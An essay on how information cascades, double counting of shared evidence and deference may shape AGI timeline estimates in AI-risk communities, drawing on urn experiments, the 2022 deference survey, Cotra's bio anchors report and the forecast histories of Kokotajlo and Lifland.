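Anderson and Holt tested the model in 1997 with urns of coloured balls. In the standard version, one urn holds two white balls and one black, and the other holds two black and one white. The experimenter picks an urn at random. Each participant draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back, then guesses aloud which urn it came from and earns money for being right. Everyone hears the earlier guesses but sees only their own ball.

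Their sequences had six participants each. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of 45 sequences, and formed but broke in 27%. Participants whose own ball contradicted the cascade went against the cascade more than a quarter of the time. So participants usually followed the others against their own evidence, though clearly less often than the theory predicts.

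Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts. Goeree and his co-authors ran sequences of 20 and 40 people at two Californian universities, using urns of nine balls split five to four or six to three. Unbroken cascades appeared in only 17 of 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of 116 sequences of 40, although in theory nearly every sequence should have ended in one permanent cascade. Cascades kept forming and collapsing, typically three or more times in a sequence.

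These collapses mostly helped. In 84% of cases, the person who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so later participants had good reason to treat the break as evidence. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21% of the time, but a right cascade gave way to a wrong one less than 6% of the time. Cascades broke less often when participants had better private evidence. In one extra session, where each ball pointed to the correct urn three times out of four, the cascade held in 28 of 30 sequences.

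Other researchers doubted that participants were following the model's reasoning at all. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than rational updating did. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, considered the existing results contradictory and ran an expanded replication with 227 people.

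The experiments suggest that people stick to their own evidence more than the theory assumes, which lets a group correct itself. AI-risk communities may not benefit as much. Every participant in these experiments had drawn a ball, while some people who repeat a timeline have never studied the question and have no evidence of their own. Banerjee's model includes such people, and they copy someone else. The experimenters also revealed the correct urn after every sequence, whereas nobody can check an AGI date until AGI arrives or the date passes.

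### Do cascades form when people state probabilities?

People in these communities usually give a date or a probability, which makes a strict cascade much less likely. Suppose Ana says 60% instead of yes. Bram's evidence points the other way and cancels hers out, so he says 50%. Chloe knows that Bram heard 60%, so she can tell from the drop that his evidence pointed to no. If he could only say yes or no, he might have flipped a coin, which would have hidden that evidence. If everyone reports exactly, and everyone knows who heard whom, each new figure reveals a new piece of evidence. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues state more generally that no cascade forms as long as people's actions always respond, even slightly, to their private evidence.

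People in Banerjee's model form herds even though they can choose any point on a line, because they are rewarded only for choosing exactly the right point. This makes it better to copy a predecessor's exact choice than to move a little away from it. AI timelines are different, because someone who prepares for AGI in 2032 will still benefit if it arrives in 2033.

Rounding is a more serious problem. Suppose the group's estimate is 90%, and everyone rounds to the nearest 10%. Dev has a little private evidence that would move him to about 88% or 92%. He says 90% in either case, so nobody learns what he knew. The review shows that if people can choose only from a fixed set of evenly spaced answers, and each has one simple signal like those in the yes-or-no model, a cascade is certain to form eventually. People who say "10%" or "2032" are also rounding, though they aren't restricted to a fixed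 list.

Many decisions that people base on timelines are also yes-or-no, such as whether to take a job in AI safety or whether to abandon a doctorate. Someone who judges how near AGI is by watching friends change careers is in much the same position as Chloe.

The people in the 1992 model, however, see each other's choices but never hear the reasons for them. Members of AI-risk communities publish long arguments for their estimates, which readers can examine. Someone who reads a good argument that AGI will take longer than Ana thinks may learn what Bram would have hidden in the model. This helps only if people with doubts write them down and others read them.

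In 2019, after spending about ten hours trying to model information cascades quantitatively, two LessWrong members posted a series of questions about them and offered up to $800 in prizes for answers. They knew the yes-or-no model, but wanted to know whether the problem disappears with continuous quantities such as probabilities and project lengths. If it doesn't, they wanted to know what determines how fast people move towards an extreme, and how far people go before they notice.

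One reply mentioned Aumann's agreement theorem, which in this setting implies that two ideal reasoners who keep telling each other their probabilities will end up agreeing. But they may agree on a figure that leaves out much of what they know. Suppose two people each flip a coin in private and state the probability that the coins match. Both will keep saying 50%, although they could find out by showing each other their coins. Another reply pointed to Judea Pearl's work on passing probabilities through a network without counting any evidence twice. A third suggested that the community read more of the existing research on networks before trying to reinvent it. The commenter guessed that this research had already taken more than 2,000 researcher-years.

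The commenter who mentioned Pearl also doubted that cascades were usually the main problem in forecasting. When researchers combine many people's forecasts, they can often make the result more accurate by moving it further from 50%. This works when the forecasters hold different evidence, and would be hard to explain if they were mostly repeating one another. That is a good reason not to assume that every group is in a cascade, but forecasters in a tournament may depend on one another much less than members of a community who read the same few authors.

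### Counting one analysis several times

A listener can infer people's evidence from their exact probabilities only by separating what is new in each report from what the speaker had already heard. A listener who can't do this may count the same evidence repeatedly.

Suppose Emil thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI before 2035, which is odds of 1 to 9. He then learns of an analysis whose result is three times as likely if AGI will arrive before then as if it won't. His odds become 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

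Now suppose that he hears the result from five people instead, and mistakes each report for a separate analysis. He starts at 10% and multiplies his odds by three for each report. Two reports bring him to 50%, three to 75% and four to 90%. All five bring him to about 96%, although the single analysis they all repeat supports only 25%.

Repetition can still add evidence. If Dev has checked the analysis for mistakes and found none, Emil has reason to trust it more. Perhaps he should now multiply his odds by four instead of three, which would give him 31%. But he needs to know that Dev checked the work and didn't just pass on the conclusion.

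Few people multiply odds in their heads, so 96% is an extreme case. The same mistake can be harder to see when everyone has some evidence of their own. Suppose the five colleagues again begin at even odds and announce their probabilities in turn. Ana and Bram have evidence for yes, and the other three have equally strong evidence for no. In the last column below, each person multiplies the odds from all earlier speakers, as if those speakers hadn't listened to each other.

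| Speaker | Own evidence | Estimate if all evidence counts once | Estimate if every earlier figure counts as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 60% | 60% |
| Bram | yes | 69% | 69% |
| Chloe | no | 60% | 69% |
| Dev | no | 50% | 84% |
| Emil | no | 40% | 96% |

Chloe, Dev and Emil each have a reason to lower the estimate, but it stays at 69% with Chloe, then rises to 84% with Dev and 96% with Emil. Chloe counts Ana's evidence twice, once from Ana and once inside Bram's figure. Dev counts it four times and Emil eight times. If the line continued, the tenth speaker would count it 256 times, and it would make up half of all the evidence counted in that person's estimate. In this simple case, they could avoid the error by listening only to the latest speaker, whose figure already includes all the earlier evidence. But people in a real community rarely know who spoke to whom, or in what order.

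This gives one answer to the LessWrong question about continuous quantities. Stating probabilities avoids the yes-or-no trap, but people who treat earlier figures as independent can still move towards an extreme, and faster with every speaker. The double counting in the last column is also much harder to correct than a cascade. A public report that is right 60% of the time would be enough to get people in a cascade to use their own evidence again, but it would lower Emil's 96% only to about 94%. So if a community barely reacts to new evidence, double counting is a better explanation than a cascade, though its members may also have good reasons for being confident.

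### How much are ten estimates worth?

People can also share evidence without repeating one another exactly. Statisticians have a simple formula for this case. If *n* estimates are equally reliable, and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of estimates is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from working out how much an average improves as more estimates are added. When errors are independent, estimates that are too high tend to offset those that are too low, and the variance of the average (its expected squared error, if the estimates are right on average) is the variance of one estimate divided by *n*. When errors are correlated, they tend to fall on the same side and cancel out less, which makes the variance larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The formula gives the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

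With ten estimates and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Asking more people hardly helps:

| Average correlation | 10 estimates | 100 estimates | Limit, however many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice, makes a hundred people worth fewer than ten independent ones.

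The correlation is between people's *errors*, so agreement alone doesn't show that it is high. If AGI does arrive in 2032, a hundred people who independently said 2032 will have agreed without making any error. The arithmetic is the same whether the errors came from deference or from a misleading graph that everyone trusted.

Measuring *r* properly would take many forecasts by the same people on questions that have since been settled. Nobody can do this for the arrival of AGI, which happens once. Any figure for the effective number of AI timelines therefore depends on a guess about how similar people's errors are. The formula still shows how much the figure changes with that guess.

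It also helps to know who copied whom. Suppose ten people give a date. Ana and four others work independently, and the remaining five copy Ana. Of the 45 possible pairs, 15 are perfectly correlated and the rest are uncorrelated, so the average correlation is one third, and averaging the ten dates is only as informative as averaging 2.5 independent ones. The group has five independent estimates, but the simple average wastes half their value by counting Ana's six times. Someone who knew about the copying could count hers once and make full use of all five.

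### What if nearly everyone listens to one person?

So far, each person has spoken once, but people in a community revise their estimates as they keep talking, and they lose track of where each influence began. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this process. Everyone starts with an estimate and, in each round, replaces it with a weighted average of their own estimate and those of the people they listen to. The 2021 review calls such models mechanistic, because people follow a fixed rule instead of working out what they can infer from each new opinion. An ideal reasoner wouldn't follow such a rule, but it may be a reasonable description of people who drift towards their friends' views.

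The colleagues' independent impressions were 2032 for Ana, 2040 for Dev, 2045 for Bram, 2050 for Chloe and 2058 for Emil, which average 2045. Suppose that in every round, each of the other four gives half the weight to Ana's estimate and half to their own current estimate, while Ana gives 80% to her own and 5% to each of theirs.

After one round, Ana has moved to 2035 and Emil to 2045. After two rounds, the five estimates span about four and a half years, down from 26 at the start. If they keep going, they agree on a date in the second half of 2036. Ana's original estimate has 71% of the weight in that date, and each of the other four has about 7%.

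Ana's share is much larger than the half that anyone else gives her in a single round, because she keeps most of her own view while the others move towards her, and the opinions she hears from them partly repeat her own earlier one. If the five original estimates had independent errors and were equally reliable, the final date would contain only as much information as 1.9 of them.

Adding more people doesn't dilute Ana's influence. Suppose she has 400 colleagues instead of four, each of whom gives her half the weight, while she spreads her 20% among them all. Her original estimate still supplies 71% of the final date. Golub and Jackson showed in 2010 that when people's starting estimates have independent errors and are right on average, a growing group settles on the truth only if the share of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Ana's share stays at 71% however many colleagues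 join on these terms, so if she is ten years too early and the others are right on average, the final date will still be about seven years too early.

Under this rule, unlike in the multiplying example, repeated averaging alone cannot move anyone's date outside the range of the group's initial estimates. But it can make the group agree far too closely. A visitor who surveys Ana and her 400 colleagues afterwards will find 401 people giving almost the same date, and their answers together provide about as much evidence as two independent estimates.

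## Whom do community members say they defer to?

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a short survey about AI timelines. Each could rank up to three sources they deferred to most. Clarke published the results with McCaffary five months later in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). Daniel Kokotajlo, who was one of the most popular answers, had suggested running the survey.

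The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and "inside view", meaning the respondent's own independent impression. Both came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Four people formed a middle group, each named about twice as often or more than anyone below them.

| Answer | How often respondents gave it | Group in the clustered count |
|---|---|---|
| Inside view | At least twice as often as any answer except Cotra | Inside view |
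| Ajeya Cotra | At least twice as often as any answer except inside view | Open Philanthropy |
| Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky | Roughly twice as often as any answer in the last row, or more | Open Philanthropy |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | The same | MIRI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | The same | His own |
| All other sources | Less often | Mostly "everyone else" |

These ratios limit how popular any source in the last row could have been. If 91 people each named up to three sources, there were at most 273 mentions. Suppose the most popular source in the last row got *k* of them. The four people in the middle group then got at least about 2*k* each, and Cotra and "inside view" at least 4*k* each, for a total of at least about 17*k*. So *k* can't have been much more than 16, and no source outside the top six was named by more than about one respondent in six.

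Clarke had suspected that the community's knowledge of timelines might all come from about ten people. Respondents named five people clearly more often than anyone else, which fits this, but he was surprised by how many different sources they named. He had also expected fewer people to answer "inside view". He concluded that someone who talked to many people about timelines could influence the community's beliefs more than he had thought.

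Respondents relied less than Clarke expected on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, and on two surveys of AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues. He thought it was good that they deferred less to the surveys, because many of the experts seemed to hold inconsistent views and forecasting AGI isn't their job.

Other people weigh the sources differently. Vasco Grilo noted in a comment that Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, had given more weight to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, and less to Cotra. If different people had answered the survey, someone else could easily have ranked first.

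### Does it matter how the answers are counted?

The simplest tally counts a third choice the same as a first, so Clarke and McCaffary also tried a weighted score that gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

Weighting the answers by rank changed the order a little, but the large gaps remained, so Cotra's lead didn't come from people listing her last. The weighting could have changed the result a lot. For example, if 40 people had named Cotra, all in third place, and 20 had named Kokotajlo, all in first, she would have led by 40 to 20 in the simple tally but lost by 40 to 60 in the weighted one.

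The weights are still arbitrary, because respondents ranked their sources without saying how much they relied on each. Someone who relies 90% on their own assessment and hardly at all on Cotra and Kokotajlo could submit the same ranking as someone who relies on all three almost equally. Both would then add the same amount to Cotra's score.

The second adjustment was to group people whose views overlap. mccaffary's *AI timelines deference*, the page that accompanies the code, gives two signs of overlap: writing the same report, and repeatedly expressing similar views in public. On this basis, Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report went into an "Open Philanthropy" cluster, and Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) into a "MIRI" cluster. Clarke added that "Open Philanthropy" was only a label, and that other groupings were possible.

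Grouping merges three of the five leading outside sources into one, leaving Open Philanthropy, MIRI and Kokotajlo. The Open Philanthropy cluster got far more mentions than the MIRI cluster, and Cotra alone got more than the whole MIRI cluster. Her name came up at least twice as often as Yudkowsky's, and his came up roughly twice as often as MIRI's, or more.

But the clustered tally counts mentions, not people. Someone who answered "Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano" added three to the Open Philanthropy total, while someone who named Cotra and two unrelated forecasters added one. A large total could mean that many people named someone in the cluster, or that fewer people each named three.

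Treating a cluster as one source also assumes that its members' errors are almost the same. The formula for the effective number of independent estimates gives about 1.1 for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, so counting them as one source loses little information. It gives 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5, in which case counting them as one loses a third of their information. Nobody knows which correlation is closer to the true one for Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano.

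Giving Kokotajlo his own cluster may overstate his independence from Cotra, because his 2021 forecast relied on her estimates of computing costs and company spending. One forum user remembers him saying in a 2022 talk that he stood on her shoulders, but couldn't find a source for the remark.

### How much does "inside view" mean?

Clarke listed the vagueness of the "inside view" answer among the survey's limitations. Respondents had to decide for themselves how much they needed to check someone else's view before calling it independent, and they may have used different standards. The survey would be fairly good news for the community if everyone who gave this answer had really worked out their own timeline, but some may not have.

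A reader's comment on *AI timelines*, a late-2023 LessWrong dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, shows how hard it can be to separate deference from independent judgment. The reader's "visceral" timelines had become much shorter over the previous few years. The reader attributed this partly to direct experience of language models, especially for coding, but said a lot of the change was "downstream of" Cotra's and Kokotajlo's models and outreach. The reader remembered spending an afternoon on an arts-and-crafts exercise that Kokotajlo had prompted, called "build your own timeline distribution".

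Someone who spends an afternoon like that could truthfully say either that they had an inside view, since they drew the curve themselves, or that they deferred to Kokotajlo, who got them to do it and may have shaped which considerations they thought about. The same reader guessed that many people were in a similar position, and was glad to hear Erdil's case for slower progress because such objections were much rarer in the reader's circles.

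Respondents may also have been tempted to say they had an inside view because that was the more flattering answer. Clarke suggested that people with inside views might have been keener to respond, because it's cool to have one. A commenter, jtm, thought anonymity wouldn't remove the problem, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they lack an inside view. He proposed the more cautious title "Who do people claim to defer to?" for the results.

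One respondent later described doing roughly this. They couldn't remember whether they had put "inside view", but thought they might have been too eager to. They said they actually had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, some overly strong intuitions, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. They knew that Cotra had said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo five or seven years, and these numbers had "trickled down" to them. They thought they would have given the two forecasts less weight if they were seeing them for the first time.

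This is only one person's account, but it describes a kind of influence that the survey would miss. The respondent wasn't deliberately trusting Cotra or Kokotajlo, and even disagreed with how they made their forecasts. Someone in this position would have no obvious reason to name either of them in the survey.

How Clarke recruited respondents may have made the temptation stronger. He advertised the survey in the post where he complained that few people had formed independent impressions, so anyone who had read the post knew he wanted people to form their own. The post also asked readers to be candid about deferring, which may have made some of them more willing to admit it. Clarke warned that the 91 respondents were probably not representative of forum users, let alone of everyone who makes decisions based on timelines. They also answered before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer people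 had seen for themselves what language models could do.

Clarke could not check people's stated sources against their predicted dates, because he had asked only for names. He said so when a LessWrong user asked whether people had explained why they deferred to these sources. If respondents who named Cotra gave dates close to hers, and those who answered "inside view" gave widely scattered ones, both groups had probably described their sources accurately. If the second group's dates were just as close to hers, some of those inside views might be borrowed, although shared evidence could produce the same pattern.

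### What if the person named is deferring too?

The variety that surprised Clarke may be partly an illusion. Suppose he had asked the five colleagues at the research institute, all of whom say 2032. Ana, who studied the question for a month, answers "inside view". Bram names Ana, Chloe names Bram, and Dev names Chloe. Emil picked up the date over lunch and thinks of it as his own, so he also answers "inside view". Clarke would count two independent thinkers and three different people whom others trust, even though all five estimates come from Ana.

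Clarke suspected that some of the less popular sources themselves deferred to people in the main clusters, which would mean there was more deference than the results showed. Tracing these chains would require asking the people respondents named whom they defer to, and then asking the people they name the same question.

Cotra wrote in a comment on *AI timelines* that she defers heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers like him at Redwood and METR. The surrounding discussion suggests that she wrote it around the beginning of 2025. She thought they understood the most important conceptual arguments about as deeply as she did, and they had much more practical experience with the most capable AI systems, while she still didn't use AI regularly in her own work.

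This is a good reason to defer, because she identifies what the others know that she doesn't and trusts only people who also understand the arguments. She also did not simply adopt their date. Her timelines had become much shorter since the dialogue, and according to *AI timelines*, the main reason she gave was that AI performance on tasks that take a person a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected.

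The comment shows how an answer to Clarke's question can go out of date. Someone who trusted Cotra in 2022 for her model, and still followed her in 2025, would by then have been relying partly on Greenblatt and his colleagues. If they also listened to Greenblatt and METR directly, they could easily think they had three separate sources when the three overlapped heavily. The comment doesn't show that Cotra was deferring to anyone in 2022, when respondents who named her could point to her own long report.

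The overlap has since grown, because Cotra has joined METR. The interviewer Rob Wiblin mentions that she recently placed third out of 413 people in a contest to forecast AI developments, so people who defer to her may still be choosing well. But they may mistake her agreement with METR's engineers for independent confirmation.

The commenter Cotra was answering, apparently Greenblatt, wrote that his timelines had been slightly shorter than hers at the time of the dialogue but had since moved to about halfway between hers and Kokotajlo's. He also wrote that AI was progressing much faster than in the future Erdil had thought most likely, so the move may owe more to evidence than to trust in Kokotajlo, though it's hard to tell from the outside.

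A follow-up comment, apparently Cotra's, describes deferring to a group. Its author had expected that by then an AI agent would book flights and shop for simple goods well enough to be worth using. No such product had appeared. This might be a sign that impressive benchmark results would take longer to matter in the real world, but the author was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" that it wasn't a big deal. The author's own intuitions were closer to those of a more skeptical commenter.

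Here deference shortened the author's timeline, or at least kept it from getting longer. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt reported the opposite effect on their own timelines.

Deferring to a consensus also requires knowing what it is, and people can misjudge this even in their own community. In a 2024 survey of about 250 people actively involved in effective altruism, about 30% thought the movement's shift towards causes concerned with the very long-term future, such as AI risk, had been positive, and about 35% disagreed. But the same people predicted that the community's answers would be noticeably more favourable. A researcher who had run larger surveys of effective altruists disputed the overall picture, because in those surveys the most engaged members did favour such causes. Whichever sample is more informative, the participants misjudged the views of people much like themselves. Nobody appears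 to have run the same test for AI timelines, though it would need only one extra survey question, asking respondents to predict the median answer.

### Has anyone repeated the survey?

No published survey since 2022 appears to have asked members of AI-risk communities whom they defer to on timelines or p(doom). In later surveys and interviews, researchers have mostly collected the estimates themselves or tried to find out what people think when they set deference aside.

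The best recent figures come from a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. Attendees were surveyed in February 2026, before the event, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the middle half ran from 14% to 50%.

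The respondents agreed much more closely on timelines than on risk, which doesn't fit well with the idea that most of them copied both estimates from the same person. They may have copied only the timeline, or they may have had similar evidence about the speed of AI progress and much less evidence about whether it will end in disaster. Several also commented that disempowerment was hard to define, which would spread out the risk estimates whatever their origin.

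In the comments, one critic called the survey an echo chamber because the organisers had invited people who partly shared an outlook, given them memos by some of its most prominent proponents, and then polled them. The critic mainly objected to the attendees' spending priorities, particularly their interest in preventing a small group of humans from using AI to seize power. An organiser accepted that some people had answered after reading the memos, but thought that many had probably answered before, and that many had considered these questions long before the event. If the organisers recorded when each person answered, they could compare early and late responses. A difference would suggest that the memos had some influence, although early respondents may also differ in other ways.

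Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people working in the field to answer as far as possible from their own model of the world, without deferring to others. Their answers should reveal more about their own reasoning than a bare number would. But this method depends on people being able to tell which of their views are their own, and the respondent who had absorbed Cotra's and Kokotajlo's numbers found that very hard.

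Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree. That is closer to asking how people form their estimates, but Field's participants were AI experts in general, not members of the communities Clarke was asking about. The LessWrong census could reach more of those members, but neither the announcement of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) nor the discussion beneath it mentions a question about deference, and the organiser was already trying to cut the survey to 70 questions.

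Without a repeat, the only evidence of whom members now defer to is what individuals choose to disclose. One EA Forum user described getting stuck on whose timeline to trust. The user thought they were very unlikely to form a more accurate view than Kokotajlo or Cotra, but could find no good way to choose between the experts. They considered, half-jokingly, assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the chosen forecaster's timeline. They later decided that this had been a mistake and that they should spend less time comparing experts and more time studying the arguments.

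## Do community estimates follow new evidence or leading figures?

Suppose Ana, the colleague whom Bram, Chloe, Dev and Emil trust most, moves her date for AGI from 2032 to 2029, and within two months the other four move theirs earlier too. They may have copied her. But if an AI company released a startling new system that spring, all five may have reacted to the same news. This is the common-cause problem, in which two things move together because a third thing moves both.

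The shared movement is therefore weak evidence of copying. Suppose the other four had a 90% chance of moving if they were copying Ana, and an 80% chance if they were only reading the news. Seeing them move multiplies the odds of copying by 90/80, or about 1.1. Now suppose Ana moved in a quiet month because she found an error in her own spreadsheet. The chance that the others all move soon afterwards might be 60% if they are copying her but only 10% if they aren't, so seeing them move multiplies the odds of copying by six.

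Suppose Ana, a leading figure, moves her AI timeline away from 2032, and other people move theirs too. There is AI news in most months, so it is hard to tell whether they followed Ana or the news. People who followed her should move after she does, though Ana may move first only because she reads the news sooner. If the news was important, people who never listen to Ana should also move. People who weighed the news can usually say what in it changed their minds, although people who copied Ana's date may have copied her explanation too. If Ana later returns to 2032, those who copied her should also go back, while those who had their own reasons for moving will want a reason to return.

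Copied mistakes are also evidence of deference. If Ana's 2029 forecast was for AI that can write software, and Emil repeats 2029 as the date for AI that can do everything, he probably didn't work out the date himself.

### How Cotra got a date from computing power

Cotra's 2020 bio anchors report is a good early case because it gave a clear figure, which she later revised, that others could adopt.

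Ajeya Cotra began by asking how many arithmetic operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. The lowest was roughly the computation a human brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 operations. The highest was roughly all the computation nervous systems did over the course of evolution, around 10^41. She weighted each anchor and combined them into one distribution, with a median near 10^35.

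She then estimated how fast training methods would become more efficient, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much more companies would spend on a single training run. In the model, transformative AI arrives once companies can afford a training run of the required size. That size is uncertain, so the model produces a distribution of dates with a median.

A simplified example shows how sensitive such a model is to its inputs. Suppose the required training run is a million times larger than anyone can afford, a gap of about 20 doublings. If spending doubles every two years, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and better methods halve the requirement every two and a half years, the gap shrinks by 1.3 doublings a year and closes in about 15 years. If spending doubles every year instead, it closes in about 11 years. At the original spending rate, a run only a thousand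 times too large would become affordable in less than eight years.

Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050. As a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out, she was forecasting software that would raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it everywhere it was profitable. In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040.

### Who adopted Cotra's date?

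Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*, has published an unusually frank history of his estimates. His median in 2021 was 2060, roughly the same as Holden Karnofsky's, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Karnofsky had drawn on Cotra's report, so Cotra probably influenced Lifland indirectly.

In July 2022, Lifland moved his timeline estimate from 2060 to 2050. Cotra announced her own ten-year shift the following month, so he was not copying her announcement, though he could have heard about her thinking before she published it. His stated reason was that AI systems had done much better than he and other forecasters expected on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Those results were public and would have given both of them a reason to move.

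By January 2024 his median was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why it changed, but thinks it was probably because progress, such as GPT-4, was faster than expected, and perhaps also because he had further digested Cotra's revision. He can't say how much each contributed.

Kokotajlo's history is stranger. In early 2020 he gave human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, which the AI Futures Project converts to a median of perhaps 2050. By November he gave a 50% chance that the point of no return, after which people could no longer steer the outcome, would come by 2030. Cotra's report came out that year. He later recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each parameter to what he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. So he seems to have started near her median and ended about 20 years away from it after using her model. (The two milestones differ and the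 2050 is a rough conversion, so the real change may have been smaller.)

He had still taken a lot from Cotra. He once said that when people asked about his timelines, he told those who had read her report why he thought AI would need less computing power than she estimated, and told those who hadn't why all discussion of timelines should start with it.

People who share a framework in this way can disagree about the date and still revise their estimates in the same direction, without copying each other. If companies start spending more than expected on training, everyone using a version of Cotra's model should move to an earlier date, whether they started at 2030 or 2050. But if the framework is wrong, their estimates will all be wrong in related ways.

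Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the model Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI timelines was wrong. If the same model could give 2030 or 2050, he asked, why not admit that people start with an intuition and then look for parameters that fit it? Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe, and said his own intuitions were still central to his forecasts.

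### Did Open Philanthropy hold people to a late date?

The exchange took place under a December 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more generally, of promoting and funding work based on AI timelines that were too long and risk estimates that were too low. His examples were Cotra's median and a report by Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him that these two reports represented the organisation's view, and that his own institute, MIRI, should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises.

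If he remembers correctly, people who wanted grants had a reason to argue as if AI were 30 years away, whatever they believed. Cotra's date would then have spread through funding incentives as well as trust.

Yudkowsky asked readers to prove him wrong with evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with earlier dates or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had publicly promoted their views. He said it wouldn't count if the organisation had only let them disagree internally, or had publicly conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared that concession to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it would sink within the week, just as passengers were starting to listen to the person telling them to get to the lifeboats.

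Several people disputed Yudkowsky's account of Open Philanthropy's views in response to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One wrote that, as far as they could tell, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and greater danger than those Yudkowsky attributed to the organization. Many staff thought such scenarios were easier to influence, and many also thought them likely. Another commenter had worked on a report by Tom Davidson about how quickly AI might improve once it starts doing AI research. Open Philanthropy published the report two months after ChatGPT appeared, but the commenter said its basic argument had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. Davidson had spent the following year adding features, running checks and responding to feedback.

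A third person described a private talk in 2018 whose hosts, around two people close to Open Philanthropy, wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that openness would convince others that AI was important to work on but not that it was dangerous.

These replies rely mostly on memory, but they suggest that Open Philanthropy may have acted on earlier dates than the one it was best known for. They are a better defence of its funding decisions than of what it publicised, because a newcomer in 2021 could easily find Cotra's estimate of 2050 but couldn't defer to a confidential talk or an unpublished spreadsheet.

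Some replies defended Cotra. One argued that her forecast had not obviously aged worse than Yudkowsky's. In 2017 he had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The commenter read this as a median of about late 2028, and guessed that Cotra's equivalent date, for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy alone, would have been around 2056. The commenter thought that if the prominent forecasts of AGI by 2027 turned out much too early, Cotra deserved credit for pushing against such views. Yudkowsky answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than to publish a bad estimate. He said he had called her date too late only because people expected him to say which way she was wrong.

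A commenter in the thread also compared Cotra's report with outsiders' forecasts. The report predicted that companies would be spending $1 billion on single training runs by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, expected the largest run to cost only $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Yudkowsky suspected that such forecasters had sensed that Open Philanthropy wanted to hear about longer timelines. The commenter thought a simpler explanation was that nearly everyone underestimated AI in the 2020s. If superforecasters were trying to match Open Philanthropy's view, they should have predicted much more spending than they did.

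Other careful forecasters expected even slower progress, so the 2050 estimate seems less specific to people who trusted Cotra. The comparison doesn't show how many effective altruists would have reached that estimate without her.

### Whose year was 2027?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was published under five names on 3 April 2025, but its date came from one person. The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when he and his colleagues wrote the first draft in January 2024. The team preferred representing one person's view to a compromise, and his co-authors thought 2027 plausible enough to help, but a reader could easily assume that all five had independently settled on that year. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but changing the date would have meant rewriting a nearly finished text.

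The history in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* makes it possible to compare him with Lifland.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Reasons Lifland gives for his change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Probably faster progress; perhaps Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | At least partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
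| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Early results from the team's model; high AI scores on research engineering tasks |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Two versions of the team's model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | The new model, with adjustments |

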